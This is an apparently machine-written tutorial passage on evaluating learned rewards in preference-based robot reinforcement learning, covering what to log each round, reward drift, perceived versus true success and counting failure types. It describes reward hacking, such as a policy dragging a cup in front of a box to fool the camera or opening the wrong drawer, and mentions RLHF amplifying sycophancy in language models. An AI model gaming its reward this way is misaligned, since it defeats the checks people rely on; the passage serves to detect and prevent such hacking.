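Once joint training begins, the policy produces behaviour that no earlier recording contains. The reward also changes with each feedback round, in which the reward model is updated after a batch of new comparisons. A score from before training soon describes a reward that the robot no longer uses, so the evaluator needs to log new measurements every round.

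### What to log at each round

| Quantity | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Success rate | the share of test attempts that pass the success test |
| True return | the average return of the same attempts under the oracle reward; without an oracle, a score for partial progress |
| Perceived success | the average score of the same attempts under the current learned reward |
| Accuracy on new comparisons | the share of newly answered pairs that the reward orders as the judge did, before it trains on them |
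| Reward change | how differently the old and new versions of the reward score the same transitions |

Perceived success should be measured on a fixed scale, because equally good attempts may have an average learned return of 40 in one round and 60 in the next. One solution is to keep a few recorded failures and successes and score them with every new version of the reward. If the failures average 10, the successes average 50 and the policy's attempts average 40, perceived success is (40 − 10)/(50 − 10) = 0.75. If the recorded failures score as high as the successes, the reward has a serious fault whatever the policy does.

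The evaluator has to compute accuracy on new comparisons before the reward model trains on them, because afterward they no longer serve as a held-out test. The accuracy also depends on how the software chose the pairs. Many systems train several reward networks and have people compare the pairs on which the networks disagree most, as Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) did in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. These pairs tend to be harder than average, so accuracy on them probably understates how good the reward is. Adding a few dozen randomly chosen pairs to each round gives a fairer figure. Judges' mistakes also lower the measured accuracy, so if they get one pair in ten wrong, even a perfect reward will score only about 90%.

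The random pairs should come from the current policy's recent attempts. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained PEBBLE on a simple task in which a point crosses a square to reach a goal. The usual ways of choosing questions, at random from all stored behaviour or by disagreement, often picked clips of places that the current policy no longer visited. Answers about those clips may have improved the reward overall but did little to improve the policy. When they asked only about recent behaviour, the policy learned faster. On simulated locomotion tasks, performance fell when they drew 20% or 50% of the questions from all stored behaviour instead.

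It can help to compute accuracy twice, once on pairs from recent attempts and once on pairs from all stored attempts. If the reward is accurate overall but not on recent pairs, it has not kept up with changes in the policy.

Even high accuracy on recent pairs shows only that the reward ranks whole clips well. Step rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1 have the same sum as 1, 1, 0 and 0, so a comparison can't distinguish them, but a policy learns very different things from them. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *PAWS*, using ten Meta-World tasks with 500 comparisons each. They fitted an advantage function, which scores how good an action is compared with the alternatives, and trained policies from recorded data. Policies that used its totals over whole segments succeeded 78% of the time on average, compared with 63% to 67% for policies that used its values for single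 steps. If accuracy is good but success is poor, the reward may therefore be giving credit to the wrong steps.

### Success in early and late rounds

In the first rounds, the success rate is often exactly zero, and it can stay there while the policy improves. To put a cup in a box, a robot must reach the cup, grasp it, lift it, carry it and let go. A robot that has learned only to reach and grasp the cup still has a success rate of 0%. Small test sets can also miss rare successes. A policy that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 78% chance of failing all of 25 test attempts, in which case the log shows 0%, as it would for a policy that never succeeds.

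The true return can distinguish these policies if the oracle reward gives credit for partial progress. Without such an oracle, the evaluator can count how many of the five stages each attempt completes. A rise from 0.5 to 1.8 stages per attempt shows that the policy is learning, even though every attempt still fails.

The success rate is most informative in the middle of training, when some attempts succeed and others fail. Once nearly every attempt succeeds, it has little room to rise and can't show that the robot has become faster or gentler.

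Real-robot experiments by Nie and colleagues show how differences between rewards can look smaller when success rates are high. They stopped each training run after 30 minutes, including resets and reward computation, and then tested the policy independently, with three runs for each reward and task. On precise insertion tasks, policies trained with Robometer's reward succeeded in 37.8% of attempts on average, and policies trained with the new reward in 60.0%. On other manipulation tasks, the averages were 81.7% and 90.0%. The gain on these other tasks was much smaller in percentage points, but it removed 45% of the remaining failures, compared with 36% on the insertion tasks.

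Other measures become more useful as the success rate levels off. *OHP-RL* (2026), which trains real robots with human help, tracks a rolling success rate, the length of each attempt, and how often people intervene. The intervention rate shows how much the robot's successes depend on that help. A log should also record the kinds of failure, because one kind can become more common even while the overall success rate rises.

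A single summary figure may not show a late decline in success. Taranovic and colleagues run 25 attempts at each evaluation point, average the results over eight neighbouring points and report the highest average. Averaging makes a lucky result less likely, but if the average climbs to 80% and then falls to 30%, the reported figure is still 80%. Success can fall like this when a policy learns to exploit its reward, so studies should report the final value as well as the peak.

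### Why the reward is a moving target

A reward that changes every round can make what the policy has already learned about which actions pay off out of date.

Suppose that after round 3 the reward model gives a reward of 0.8 for holding the gripper just above the cup. People then reject several clips in which the robot hovers there, and after round 4 the model gives 0.2. The policy has trained for a round to hover and now has to unlearn it.

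On-policy algorithms learn only from attempts that the current policy has just made, then discard them, so outdated rewards soon disappear. Lee and colleagues explain that Christiano and colleagues used such algorithms to limit the effects of a changing reward. Off-policy algorithms need far fewer attempts because they store past transitions in a replay buffer and reuse them. But each stored transition keeps its original reward, so after round 4 the buffer contains 0.8 for some hovering steps and 0.2 for others.

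*PEBBLE* (2021) solves this problem by relabelling. After each update of the reward model, the software replaces every reward stored in the buffer with the new model's value. The states and actions stay the same, so the robot doesn't have to repeat any attempts. In the example, all the hovering steps now have a reward of 0.2.

Relabelling makes the stored rewards consistent with each other, but not necessarily correct. It also doesn't change the algorithm's value estimates (its predictions of future return), which reflect the old reward until further training corrects them. Success may therefore dip briefly after a reward update. An evaluator can avoid recording these dips by testing the policy just before each update.

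### Measuring reward stability

Metcalf and colleagues measured how much a learned reward changes during training. They were testing REED (Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics), a method that also trains the reward network to predict an encoded version of the next state from the current state and action. This extra training can use every transition in the buffer, including the many that no judge has seen. The researchers expected it to make the network's rewards more stable.

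Their measure of stability is the variance of the predicted reward for the same transition across updates. Averaging over all stored transitions gives a single number:

$$V = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(s,a)\in B}\operatorname{Var}_k\left[\hat r_k(s,a)\right]$$

Here B is the set of stored transitions and $\hat r_k$ is the reward after update k. A transition that gets rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 after three updates has a variance of 0.027, while one that gets 0.4 each time has a variance of 0.

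Metcalf and colleagues compared PEBBLE with and without REED on two simulated walking tasks, with ten runs each. Rewards were more stable with REED when there were few comparisons, but there was little difference from 500 comparisons upwards. The next table shows this result alongside the policies' true returns with a simulated teacher that makes no mistakes. The returns are given as fractions of an oracle-trained policy's return.

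| Task | Comparisons | Stability | True return without REED | True return with REED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | better with REED | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Walker | 500 | similar | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Quadruped | 50 | better with REED | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Quadruped | 500 | similar | 0.56 | 1.10 |

On Walker, REED's advantage in return shrinks along with its advantage in stability, as we would expect if stability helps the policy learn. On Quadruped, the return at 500 comparisons is almost twice as high with REED as without it, although stability is about the same. Stability can't account for that gap, and Metcalf and colleagues call stability only a partial explanation of REED's success.

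The variance also depends on the scale of the reward. Suppose a reward model scores three transitions 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. One update doubles the scores to 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4, which doesn't change the best policy. Another swaps the last two scores, giving 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, which may well change it. The average variance is 0.055 for the doubling but only 0.015 for the swap.

*Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) limits predicted rewards to between −1 and 1, because many different rewards fit the same comparisons. This stops the values from growing indefinitely, but they can still stretch or shift within the limits. For the log, it is better to rescale each version of the reward to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before comparing them. In the example, the average variance is then 0 for the doubling and 0.25 for the swap.

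With two versions, the rescaled measure equals (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the Pearson correlation between their scores. A value of 0 means the scores differ at most by a constant offset and a positive scale factor, 0.5 means they are uncorrelated, and 1 means the new version reverses the old one. The EPIC distance is the square root of the same quantity, computed after removing potential shaping.

The evaluator should score a fixed set of transitions in every round, since the contents of the buffer keep changing. A second set from the latest policy's attempts is useful because a reward can stabilise for old behaviour while still changing for new behaviour.

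Low variance shows only that the reward has stopped changing. A model that gives every transition the same value is stable, and so is one that consistently rewards the wrong behavior. A large change can also be an improvement, especially in early rounds, when the reward model still has many errors.

Drift is easier to interpret alongside a measure of performance. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports both over five epochs, or passes through the training data, for language models rather than robots. Its drift measure, which differs from REED's, tracks how far the variance of the training signal has moved from its initial profile. In the runs with the larger reward model and no correction for drift, the measure rose from 0.04 to 0.27 between the second and fifth epochs, while the language model's win rate on a benchmark of chatbot answers fell by 8.1 percentage points.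 In the first epoch, when drift was low, correcting for it made almost no difference.

### Comparing perceived success with true success

A policy can improve steadily according to the learned reward without getting any better at the task. Logging perceived and true success side by side makes this visible.

| Perceived success | True success | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
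| High | Low | the policy exploits errors in the reward | watch the attempts with the highest learned scores |
| Low | Low | the reward gives too weak a signal, or the algorithm failed to optimise it | score recorded successes with the current reward |
| Low | High | the reward undervalues good behaviour, or its scale has shifted | rescore the reference recordings |
| High | High | the reward and the success test agree on this behaviour | look for failures among the high-scoring attempts |

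High perceived and low true success can also mean that the success test is too strict, which is another reason to watch the attempts.

When both success and reward are low, the cause may be the reward itself, or it may be the algorithm or too little exploration. Scoring recorded successes helps to separate these explanations. If they score no higher than the policy's failures, the reward is at fault. If they do score higher, the evaluator should check how the reward changes during each recording. A reward that stays flat until the last moment gives the policy almost nothing to learn from. If the reward rises steadily throughout, the algorithm or too little exploration is the more likely cause.

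*SOLE-R1* provides recent evidence of both kinds of failure. It presents a video-language model that estimates a robot's progress at each step. The model was not fitted to human choices, but perceived and true success can be compared in the same way for any learned reward. *SOLE-R1* trained policies from random initial behaviour on 40 tasks, using only the model's progress estimates as the reward, and did the same with several other models. Policies reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1's reward, but on only 7 with GPT-5's and 5 with Gemini's.

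The study then compared perceived success, the highest progress estimate in each attempt, with true success, the highest oracle reward, averaging each over a policy's attempts. Most failures with GPT-5 and the Gemini models combined high perceived success with true success near zero, which is called reward hacking. Most failures with SOLE-R1 were low on both measures, which the paper calls signal-limited. In many of these, the predicted reward barely correlated with the true reward during the attempt. The robot hovered near an object or kept tapping a handle, and its reward hardly changed.

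The researchers also reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and gave each failure one main cause.

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief event, such as first contact | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Misjudged an object's state because the view was unclear | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Gave credit for merely looking close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
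| Reported success that the images contradicted | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The first two errors usually kept SOLE-R1's reward too low, so the policy got no credit for real progress. The most common error for the other three models was a false report of success, which the policy could exploit. With so few rollouts, differences of a few points between the models mean little, but the gap between 9% and 35% or more is large.

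Changes to SOLE-R1's training affected which type of failure was more common. Reward hacking increased when the model was trained only on expert recordings and partly reversed copies of them. This data included too few real failures for the model to learn to distinguish attempts that only looked nearly finished from those that were. When the model no longer had to write out its reasoning before giving a score, its rewards became flatter and noisier, and signal-limited failures increased.

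Using the highest score in each attempt makes perceived success sensitive to brief errors. Suppose a model has an independent 1% chance of wrongly scoring each frame as complete. An attempt of 100 frames then has a 63% chance of containing at least one such error and receiving a perfect score. The average score is less sensitive to these errors.

In an earlier case, *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) fitted an image-based reward directly to preferences, using 150 rankings of three videos each from a simulated judge. The task was for a simulated arm to push two objects together into a goal area. After 350 epochs of policy training, the policy scored highly under this reward, but its true success rate was still near zero. Because the score had risen, the algorithm was clearly optimising the reward, so the reward itself was at fault.

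The reward was frozen before policy training began, so it stayed stable, but it was still wrong. On 100 recorded videos, its values had an average rank correlation of 0.38 with the true reward. This partial agreement on recorded behaviour wasn't enough to train a working policy. Maps of which image regions most influenced the network highlighted the robot arm and the background rather than the objects.

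### Diagnosing a training log

In the following invented log, a robot arm is learning from human comparisons to put a cup in a box. Each entry comes from 25 test attempts and 50 random pairs of recent clips. Progress is the average share of the five stages completed per attempt. Reward change is the rescaled measure, computed on a fixed set of transitions from the early rounds.

| Round | Success | Progress | Perceived success | Accuracy on new pairs | Reward change |
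|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0.12 | 0.20 | 60% | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0% | 0.36 | 0.32 | 80% | 0.03 |
| 12 | 68% | 0.84 | 0.80 | 82% | 0.08 |
| 20 | 24% | 0.52 | 0.97 | 58% | 0.01 |

**Round 2** is too early to judge, so the sensible decision is to keep training. With 50 pairs, an accuracy of 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing, and a reward change of 0.30 means the latest two versions of the reward have a correlation of only 0.4.

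**Round 6** still shows no success, but progress has tripled. The robot now reaches the cup in most attempts and often grasps it. Perceived success is also low, so nothing suggests exploitation. If progress had already been this high in rounds 4 and 5, the evaluator should check for a weak reward signal. For example, the recorded successes might score well overall while their reward stays flat from the moment the gripper closes until the cup is in the box. Lifting the cup would then earn the robot no extra reward, so the next questions should compare clips in which it lifts the cup with clips in which it only holds it.

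**Round 12** is the best entry. Success, progress and perceived success have risen together. An accuracy of 82% is close to the maximum if the judges misjudge one pair in ten. The reward has changed more than it had at round 6, as expected after new questions about lifting. The team should save the policy and the reward now, in case a later round makes them worse. They can also use the saved reward to train a new policy later.

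In **round 20**, the robot exploits the reward. Perceived success is almost perfect, but actual success has fallen from 17 attempts out of 25 to 6, too large a drop to blame on chance. The recordings show that in most failures the robot grasps the cup and drags it in front of the box, so that it appears on camera to be inside. The reward change is the lowest in the log, so an evaluator who looked only at stability would have ranked this round best. The fixed transitions come from the early rounds and contain no examples of the trick. Accuracy on recent pairs reveals the problem, because people reject the clips with higher predicted reward.

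The same fall in accuracy could also occur because people's preferences have changed. *Controllable AI* (2026) distinguishes a reward that has gone stale in this way from one that the policy exploits. To tell them apart, the evaluator can ask the judges to compare some of the early pairs again. If their answers have changed, the reward is out of date, and giving old comparisons less weight may help. If they answer as before, the policy has probably found behaviour that the reward scores wrongly.

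The recordings in this log already suggest exploitation. The team can return to the policy from round 12, ask people to compare the camera trick with real successes, update the reward and relabel the buffer. A penalty for moving too far from the round 12 policy would make a new trick less likely, but *Controllable AI* points out that such a penalty doesn't repair the reward.

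## Checking which failures rise along with success

In the training log above, a falling success rate revealed the problem. But a learned reward can also teach a policy a particular mistake while the success rate rises, so the evaluator has to count each kind of failure separately to find the mistake.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer started partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer out by more than another 20 mm, and as "other" if it didn't. These labels came from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions.

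The starting policy was a diffusion policy, a network that produces a short sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. It had learned from demonstrations and never trained on a learned reward. The researchers fine-tuned it with PPO in ten runs, each with 40 rounds of 126 attempts. In five runs, the reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success, based on eight frames of each attempt. In the other five, it was the simulator's completion signal, the oracle reward here, which rises as the middle drawer opens and reaches its maximum at 54 mm. The researchers then tested the starting policy and all ten final policies on the same 512 evaluation seeds, each of which fixes the random numbers used in one attempt.

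The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and made the wrong-object mistake in 14.1%. The table shows the percentage-point change in each rate and includes two more rewards.

| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
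| Simulator's completion signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Success rose in every Robometer run, but the wrong-object rate also rose, from 14% to 25%, which the success rate alone would not have shown. Wrong-object failures increased by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the Robometer runs and by no more than 4.1 points in any completion run. Only two of the 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five separate the results this completely, so the probability of such a split by chance is 0.008. Three more runs with each reward showed the same pattern.

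Robometer's published recipe rewards progress at every step and ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. On a separate set of drawer attempts, 89% of failures involving the wrong object passed that threshold, compared with 73% of successes.

The wrong-object rate understates the problem, because an attempt that opens both drawers counts as a success. Over all eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, of which 5.1 came from attempts that also pulled out the upper drawer. With the completion signal, success rose by 14.5 points, of which 3.7 came from such attempts.

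The researchers also ran the policies, without further training, on a real arm with a matching cabinet. Each row of the next table covers 120 trials, and the two rows for trained policies each combine results from three policies.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

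The last two wrong-object rates differ by 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, so we can be fairly confident about which rate is higher but not about how much higher it is. The two success rates are too close to tell apart with this many trials, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

### Why the usual checks pass

Robometer looked accurate on this task before training began. Its AUROC on the starting policy's 512 attempts was 0.850, meaning that a random success had an 85% chance of outscoring a random failure. When the failures were limited to wrong-object ones, the AUROC was 0.539, barely better than guessing.

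The overall AUROC is a weighted average of the AUROCs for each kind of failure:

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda\,A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{other}}$$

Here λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. The 512 attempts were 88 successes (17.2%), 72 wrong-object failures (14.1%) and 352 other failures (68.8%), so λ is 72/424, or 0.17. Robometer's AUROC against the other failures was 0.914. The formula gives 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85.

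With this mix of failures, the overall AUROC is a very poor measure of how well Robometer handles the wrong drawer. If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the first term would be zero and the overall AUROC would still be 0.76, compared with 0.93 if it had ranked them all correctly.

Luo and colleagues also ran the experiment on a second drawer layout, with a starting policy that had already trained on learned rewards. Across nearly 21,000 attempts, wrong-object failures usually scored higher than successes (AUROC 0.372), even though the overall AUROC was fairly high at 0.813.

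The weights also change with the policy. In the first experiment, Robometer training raised λ from 0.17 to about 0.34. If the two component AUROCs stayed the same, the overall AUROC would fall from 0.85 to 0.79 even though the reward model was frozen. Overall AUROCs from two policies are therefore hard to compare without the failure counts.

To see what Robometer's scores depended on, the researchers kept the recorded frames and changed only the instruction. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, nearly all the scores dropped close to zero, so they did depend on the kind of action. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, successful attempts at opening the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while attempts that had opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer detected drawer opening but didn't reliably match the drawer to the instruction, and RoboReward-8B made the same mistake.

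Liang and colleagues included wrong-instruction examples in Robometer's training by pairing a video of one task with the instruction for another. These examples didn't teach it to distinguish which drawer moves, perhaps because two tasks drawn from a large dataset usually differ in much more than that. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which a robot performs the same action on a different object in the same scene.

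### Which outcomes become more frequent

Most of the starting policy's attempts achieved little and scored low, while opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored far higher. Training on Robometer therefore replaced low-scoring failures with successes and wrong-object failures.

A standard result makes this precise. Suppose training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The best policy then produces an attempt τ with probability

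$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where π₀(τ) is the attempt's probability under the starting policy, r(τ) is its reward and β is the weight of the penalty. The formula multiplies each probability by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales them all to sum to 1. A smaller β allows the policy to move further from its starting point.

As long as the policy stays close to that point, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average reward is higher than the average of the attempts it competes with, even if it scores lower than success. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived the same condition for language models in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where training on human preferences can make a model agree more often with a user's false beliefs.

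Suppose 20% of a policy's attempts succeed and score 0.7, 10% open the wrong drawer and score 0.6, and 70% achieve nothing and score 0.1. The average score is 0.27, so successes and wrong-drawer failures both score above it. With 1/β = 2, the three factors are e^1.4 = 4.06, e^1.2 = 3.32 and e^0.2 = 1.22. Multiplying them by the starting shares gives 0.81, 0.33 and 0.85, and dividing each result by their total of 2.00 gives new shares of about 41%, 17% and 43%.

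The table continues the example with stronger optimisation. The last two columns show what happens if success scores 0.6 and the wrong drawer 0.7.

| 1/β | Success | Wrong drawer | No progress | Success, scores swapped | Wrong drawer, scores swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 41% | 17% | 43% | 35% | 21% |
| 5 | 68% | 21% | 12% | 47% | 39% |
| 10 | 84% | 15% | 1% | 42% | 57% |
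| 20 | 94% | 6% | 0% | 21% | 79% |

With the original scores, the reward correctly ranks success first, yet wrong-drawer failures double before stronger optimisation starts to reduce them. With the scores swapped, success also rises at first, but then wrong-drawer failures become the most common outcome. Someone who stopped training at 1/β = 2 would see success rising in both cases.

The first drawer experiment resembled the early rows of the original case. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. Comparing attempts with the same seed on the second layout also supports the explanation. Over five runs, 302 attempts that had failed in other ways became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures, but only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

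The takeover also occurred when Luo and colleagues left the diffusion network unchanged and trained only a selector that chose one of 24 noise sequences for it. In one run with Robometer's reward, success fell from 12 to 4 of 64 attempts, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Across 26 combinations of task, reward and training run, the formula's predicted changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes.

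When the whole network is trained, the formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For Robometer in the first drawer experiment, it predicted a rise of 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, but the measured rise was 10.9 over five runs and 10.2 over all eight. One reason is that the formula only models changes in how often the starting policy's existing behaviours occur, while training can create new ones. Shapira and colleagues add that under strong optimisation, a few attempts with extremely high rewards can matter more than the average.

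### Checking a reward before training on it

The rule requires only attempts by the starting policy, so an evaluator can apply it before any training. The evaluator runs that policy once, labels every attempt, scores it with the candidate reward, and compares each failure type's average score with its competitors' averages. Luo and colleagues needed 120 to 512 attempts for this check, compared with 5,040 for a single training run.

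Working out which attempts compete can be difficult. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt, so the right comparison was with the overall average. A stacking task needed a different comparison. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy, either blue or a very similar red. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position. In one scene with the similar decoy, 74% of its stacks used the cube in the first position, and after the researchers swapped the cubes, 78% used the cube now in that position. If training made the policy favour one position, it would therefore replace target stacks with decoy stacks, or the reverse.

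The researchers settled on their predictions for each of three placements before training on it. The table shows Robometer's average scores for the starting policy's attempts.

| Placement | Decoy stacks | Target stacks | All attempts | Prediction | Rate of decoy stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in first position, red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.33 | rise | 20% → 69% |
| Target in second position, red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.34 | no rise | 18% → 0% |
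| Target in first position, red and blue decoys | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.30 | no rise | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the first placement, training on the simulator's success signal eliminated decoy stacks, so the task itself was learnable. In the other two placements, Robometer training raised success to 88% and 84%.

In the second placement, decoy stacks scored well above the average for all attempts, so the comparison used for the drawer would have wrongly predicted a rise in decoy stacks. Only the comparison with target stacks predicted correctly. As here, an evaluator may have to move objects to find out what the policy treats as alternatives.

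The third placement shows that scores in one situation can affect what the policy does in another. The red decoy stood in the same position as in the first placement, where the policy had come to favour it. But the policy chose one position for both colours, and Robometer's very low scores for blue stacks pushed that choice towards the target. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found a related effect in language models. When a faulty checker accepted one wrong answer per question, training increased the use of wrong answers more if the checker accepted the same one for many questions.

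The check's prediction was right in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues trained the whole network, and they made seven of the predictions in advance. This is strong evidence for these settings, but the studies are not independent tests because they cover only two tasks and reuse the same few starting policies. The check would also have given a warning on real footage. In the starting policy's trials on the physical arm, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts.

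### Removing credit for the wrong object

If the check predicts that a type of failure will rise, stopping training earlier only limits the increase, and the reward has to change to prevent it. On the second drawer layout, wrong-object failures were up by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40.

Luo and colleagues edited the images that Robometer received. After each attempt, they restored the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its initial position, and rendered the frame again. An attempt that had opened only the upper drawer now appeared to have opened nothing. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, so the check no longer predicted a rise in these failures. The average score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

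The training results confirmed this. In the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as with the completion signal. In the stacking placement where decoy stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained on the edited images made the wrong-object mistake in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on the originals.

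Rendering the frames again without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement came from putting the objects back. Training on a simpler rule, which removed the reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm, cut success from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts. Of the starting policy's 88 successful attempts, 85 had nudged another drawer.

The repair needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore and edit the scene. It also can't remove credit for a mistake with the correct object, such as putting the right cube in the wrong box. If the robot has to move an unnamed obstacle out of the way, putting the obstacle back would hide necessary work.

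Another option is to train a success classifier on labelled attempts. In six runs on the second drawer layout, using a small classifier of this kind as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Its labels came from the simulator, so a project without a simulator would need people to label the attempts.

### How far the findings reach

The experiments covered two simulated tasks, each with a conspicuous wrong object nearby, and the hardware trials covered only the drawer. Even with these tasks, wrong-object failures clearly increased in only 11 of the 29 combinations in the selector experiments. Those 11 included all five drawer runs with Robometer but none of the six with LIV, an older reward model that compares an image with the instruction.

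Other reward models and other mistakes need their own tests. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used 1,117 videos of real robots to test 27 systems that score robot behaviour. One of its measures, false credit, is the share of certain failed attempts that score at least as high as the median completed attempt at the same task. These failures include movements that had no effect and attempts that involved the wrong object or destination. False credit was low for Robometer but at least half for TOPReward.

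Robometer's good result there is consistent with the drawer experiment, because false credit depends on which failures are in the test set, and a reward with low average false credit can still score one particular mistake highly. A failure can also become more common without scoring as high as a success, as the example with 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 shows. False credit is useful for comparing reward models, but it can't replace a check on the policy that will be trained.

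The most serious limit of every check in this section is that someone has to name the failure types in advance. If Luo and colleagues had recorded only success and failure, the fall in total failures would have hidden the rise in wrong-object failures. The checks also can't warn about a mistake that the starting policy never makes, because that mistake has no score to compare.

### How to list and count failure types

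1. **Write the list before training.** Take each part of the instruction (the object, the action, the destination, the order of steps) and ask how the robot could get it wrong while appearing to make progress. Liang, Lin and colleagues suggest further cases: a movement that has no effect, such as wiping without removing the stain, and a result that the robot achieves and then undoes. Tian and colleagues built lists of common failures from evaluators' written comments, which included grasping the right object but never releasing it and leaving an object unstable.

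2. **Add failures from the policy's own attempts.** Watch a random sample of the starting policy's failures and all those with the highest learned scores. *FailBench* (2026), a test of how well vision-language models judge robot success, separates failures that arose naturally from ones that people planned or created by editing recordings. Natural failures show what this policy already does, while staged ones can provide scores for mistakes it hasn't made yet.

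3. **Give every type a measurable definition.** Each attempt should get exactly one outcome label, with a separate mark for side effects that can accompany success, such as opening a second drawer. If a definition uses a threshold, try several. The drawer result held for every threshold from 5 to 40 mm.

4. **Label and score the starting policy's attempts.** For each type, record the count, the average learned score and the AUROC against successes. Then compare the average score with that of the attempts the type could replace. If it is higher, expect that failure to become more common, and repair the reward before training.

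5. **Repeat the count after training, with the same seeds or starting positions.** The labels must not depend on the learned reward. A table of each attempt's outcome before and after training shows whether a new failure replaced a success or another failure. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a measure called the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate for a similar purpose, to separate failures caused by training from those that the starting model already had.

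6. **Compare the changes with those under an oracle reward, if there is one.** Some failures may become more common with any reward, simply because the robot now reaches objects more often. In the drawer task, the useful comparison was between a rise of 10.9 points and one of 1.6.

7. **Keep checking the "other" category.** Watch its highest-scoring attempts after every round of testing. If several show the same mistake, give it a name and relabel the earlier recordings too, so that the counts before and after training use the same list.

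## Measuring the gap to a policy trained on the oracle reward

The gap in success rate between a policy trained on the learned reward and one trained on the oracle reward is a better measure of the learned reward than the first policy's success rate alone, because a hard task or a weak algorithm holds back both policies. If the policy trained on the learned reward succeeds 40% of the time, that suggests the reward is good when the oracle policy reaches 42% on the same task, but poor when it reaches 95%.

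### Setting up the comparison

The evaluator trains one policy on the learned reward and another on the oracle reward, then scores both by the same measure, usually true return or success rate. The two training runs should differ only in the reward, with the same algorithm, starting policy, recorded data and number of practice attempts.

Some differences in how the two policies are trained are easy to overlook. PEBBLE's policies explore without a task before they receive any reward, so Lee and colleagues had B-Pref's oracle-trained policies do the same. Rewards can also differ in scale, and some algorithms are sensitive to that. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) rescaled all rewards, including the oracle's, to run from 0 to 1 before training. If researchers tune the algorithm's settings for the learned reward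 but use default settings for the oracle, the gap will look too small.

Even a careful comparison doesn't separate the possible causes of a gap. A large gap may come from too few human answers, wrong answers, or a reward network that wasn't trained long enough. In joint training, the policy also has to learn from a changing reward, while the oracle-trained policy has a fixed one. If the oracle reward has a loophole, a gap of zero may only mean that both policies found it.

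### Normalised return

B-Pref expresses the gap as a ratio:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average true return of the policy trained from preferences}}{\text{average true return of the oracle-trained policy}}$$

If a walking robot earns a return of 600 after learning from preferences and 800 after training on the oracle reward, its normalised return is 600/800, or 0.75. Lee and colleagues calculate this ratio for different numbers of comparisons, which shows how quickly the gap closes as comparisons are added.

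The ratio only makes sense if a return of zero means that the robot achieved nothing. If the oracle reward gave one extra point per step over 1,000 steps, the same two policies would earn 1,600 and 1,800, and the ratio would rise to 0.89 even though the robots behaved exactly as before. The ratio is even more misleading when returns are negative. In Tien and colleagues' reaching task, the true returns of −42.7 and −5.6 give a normalised return of 7.6, which would normally mean that the learned policy far outperformed the one trained on the oracle reward, but it succeeded in only 10% of attempts.

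### The oracle regret ratio

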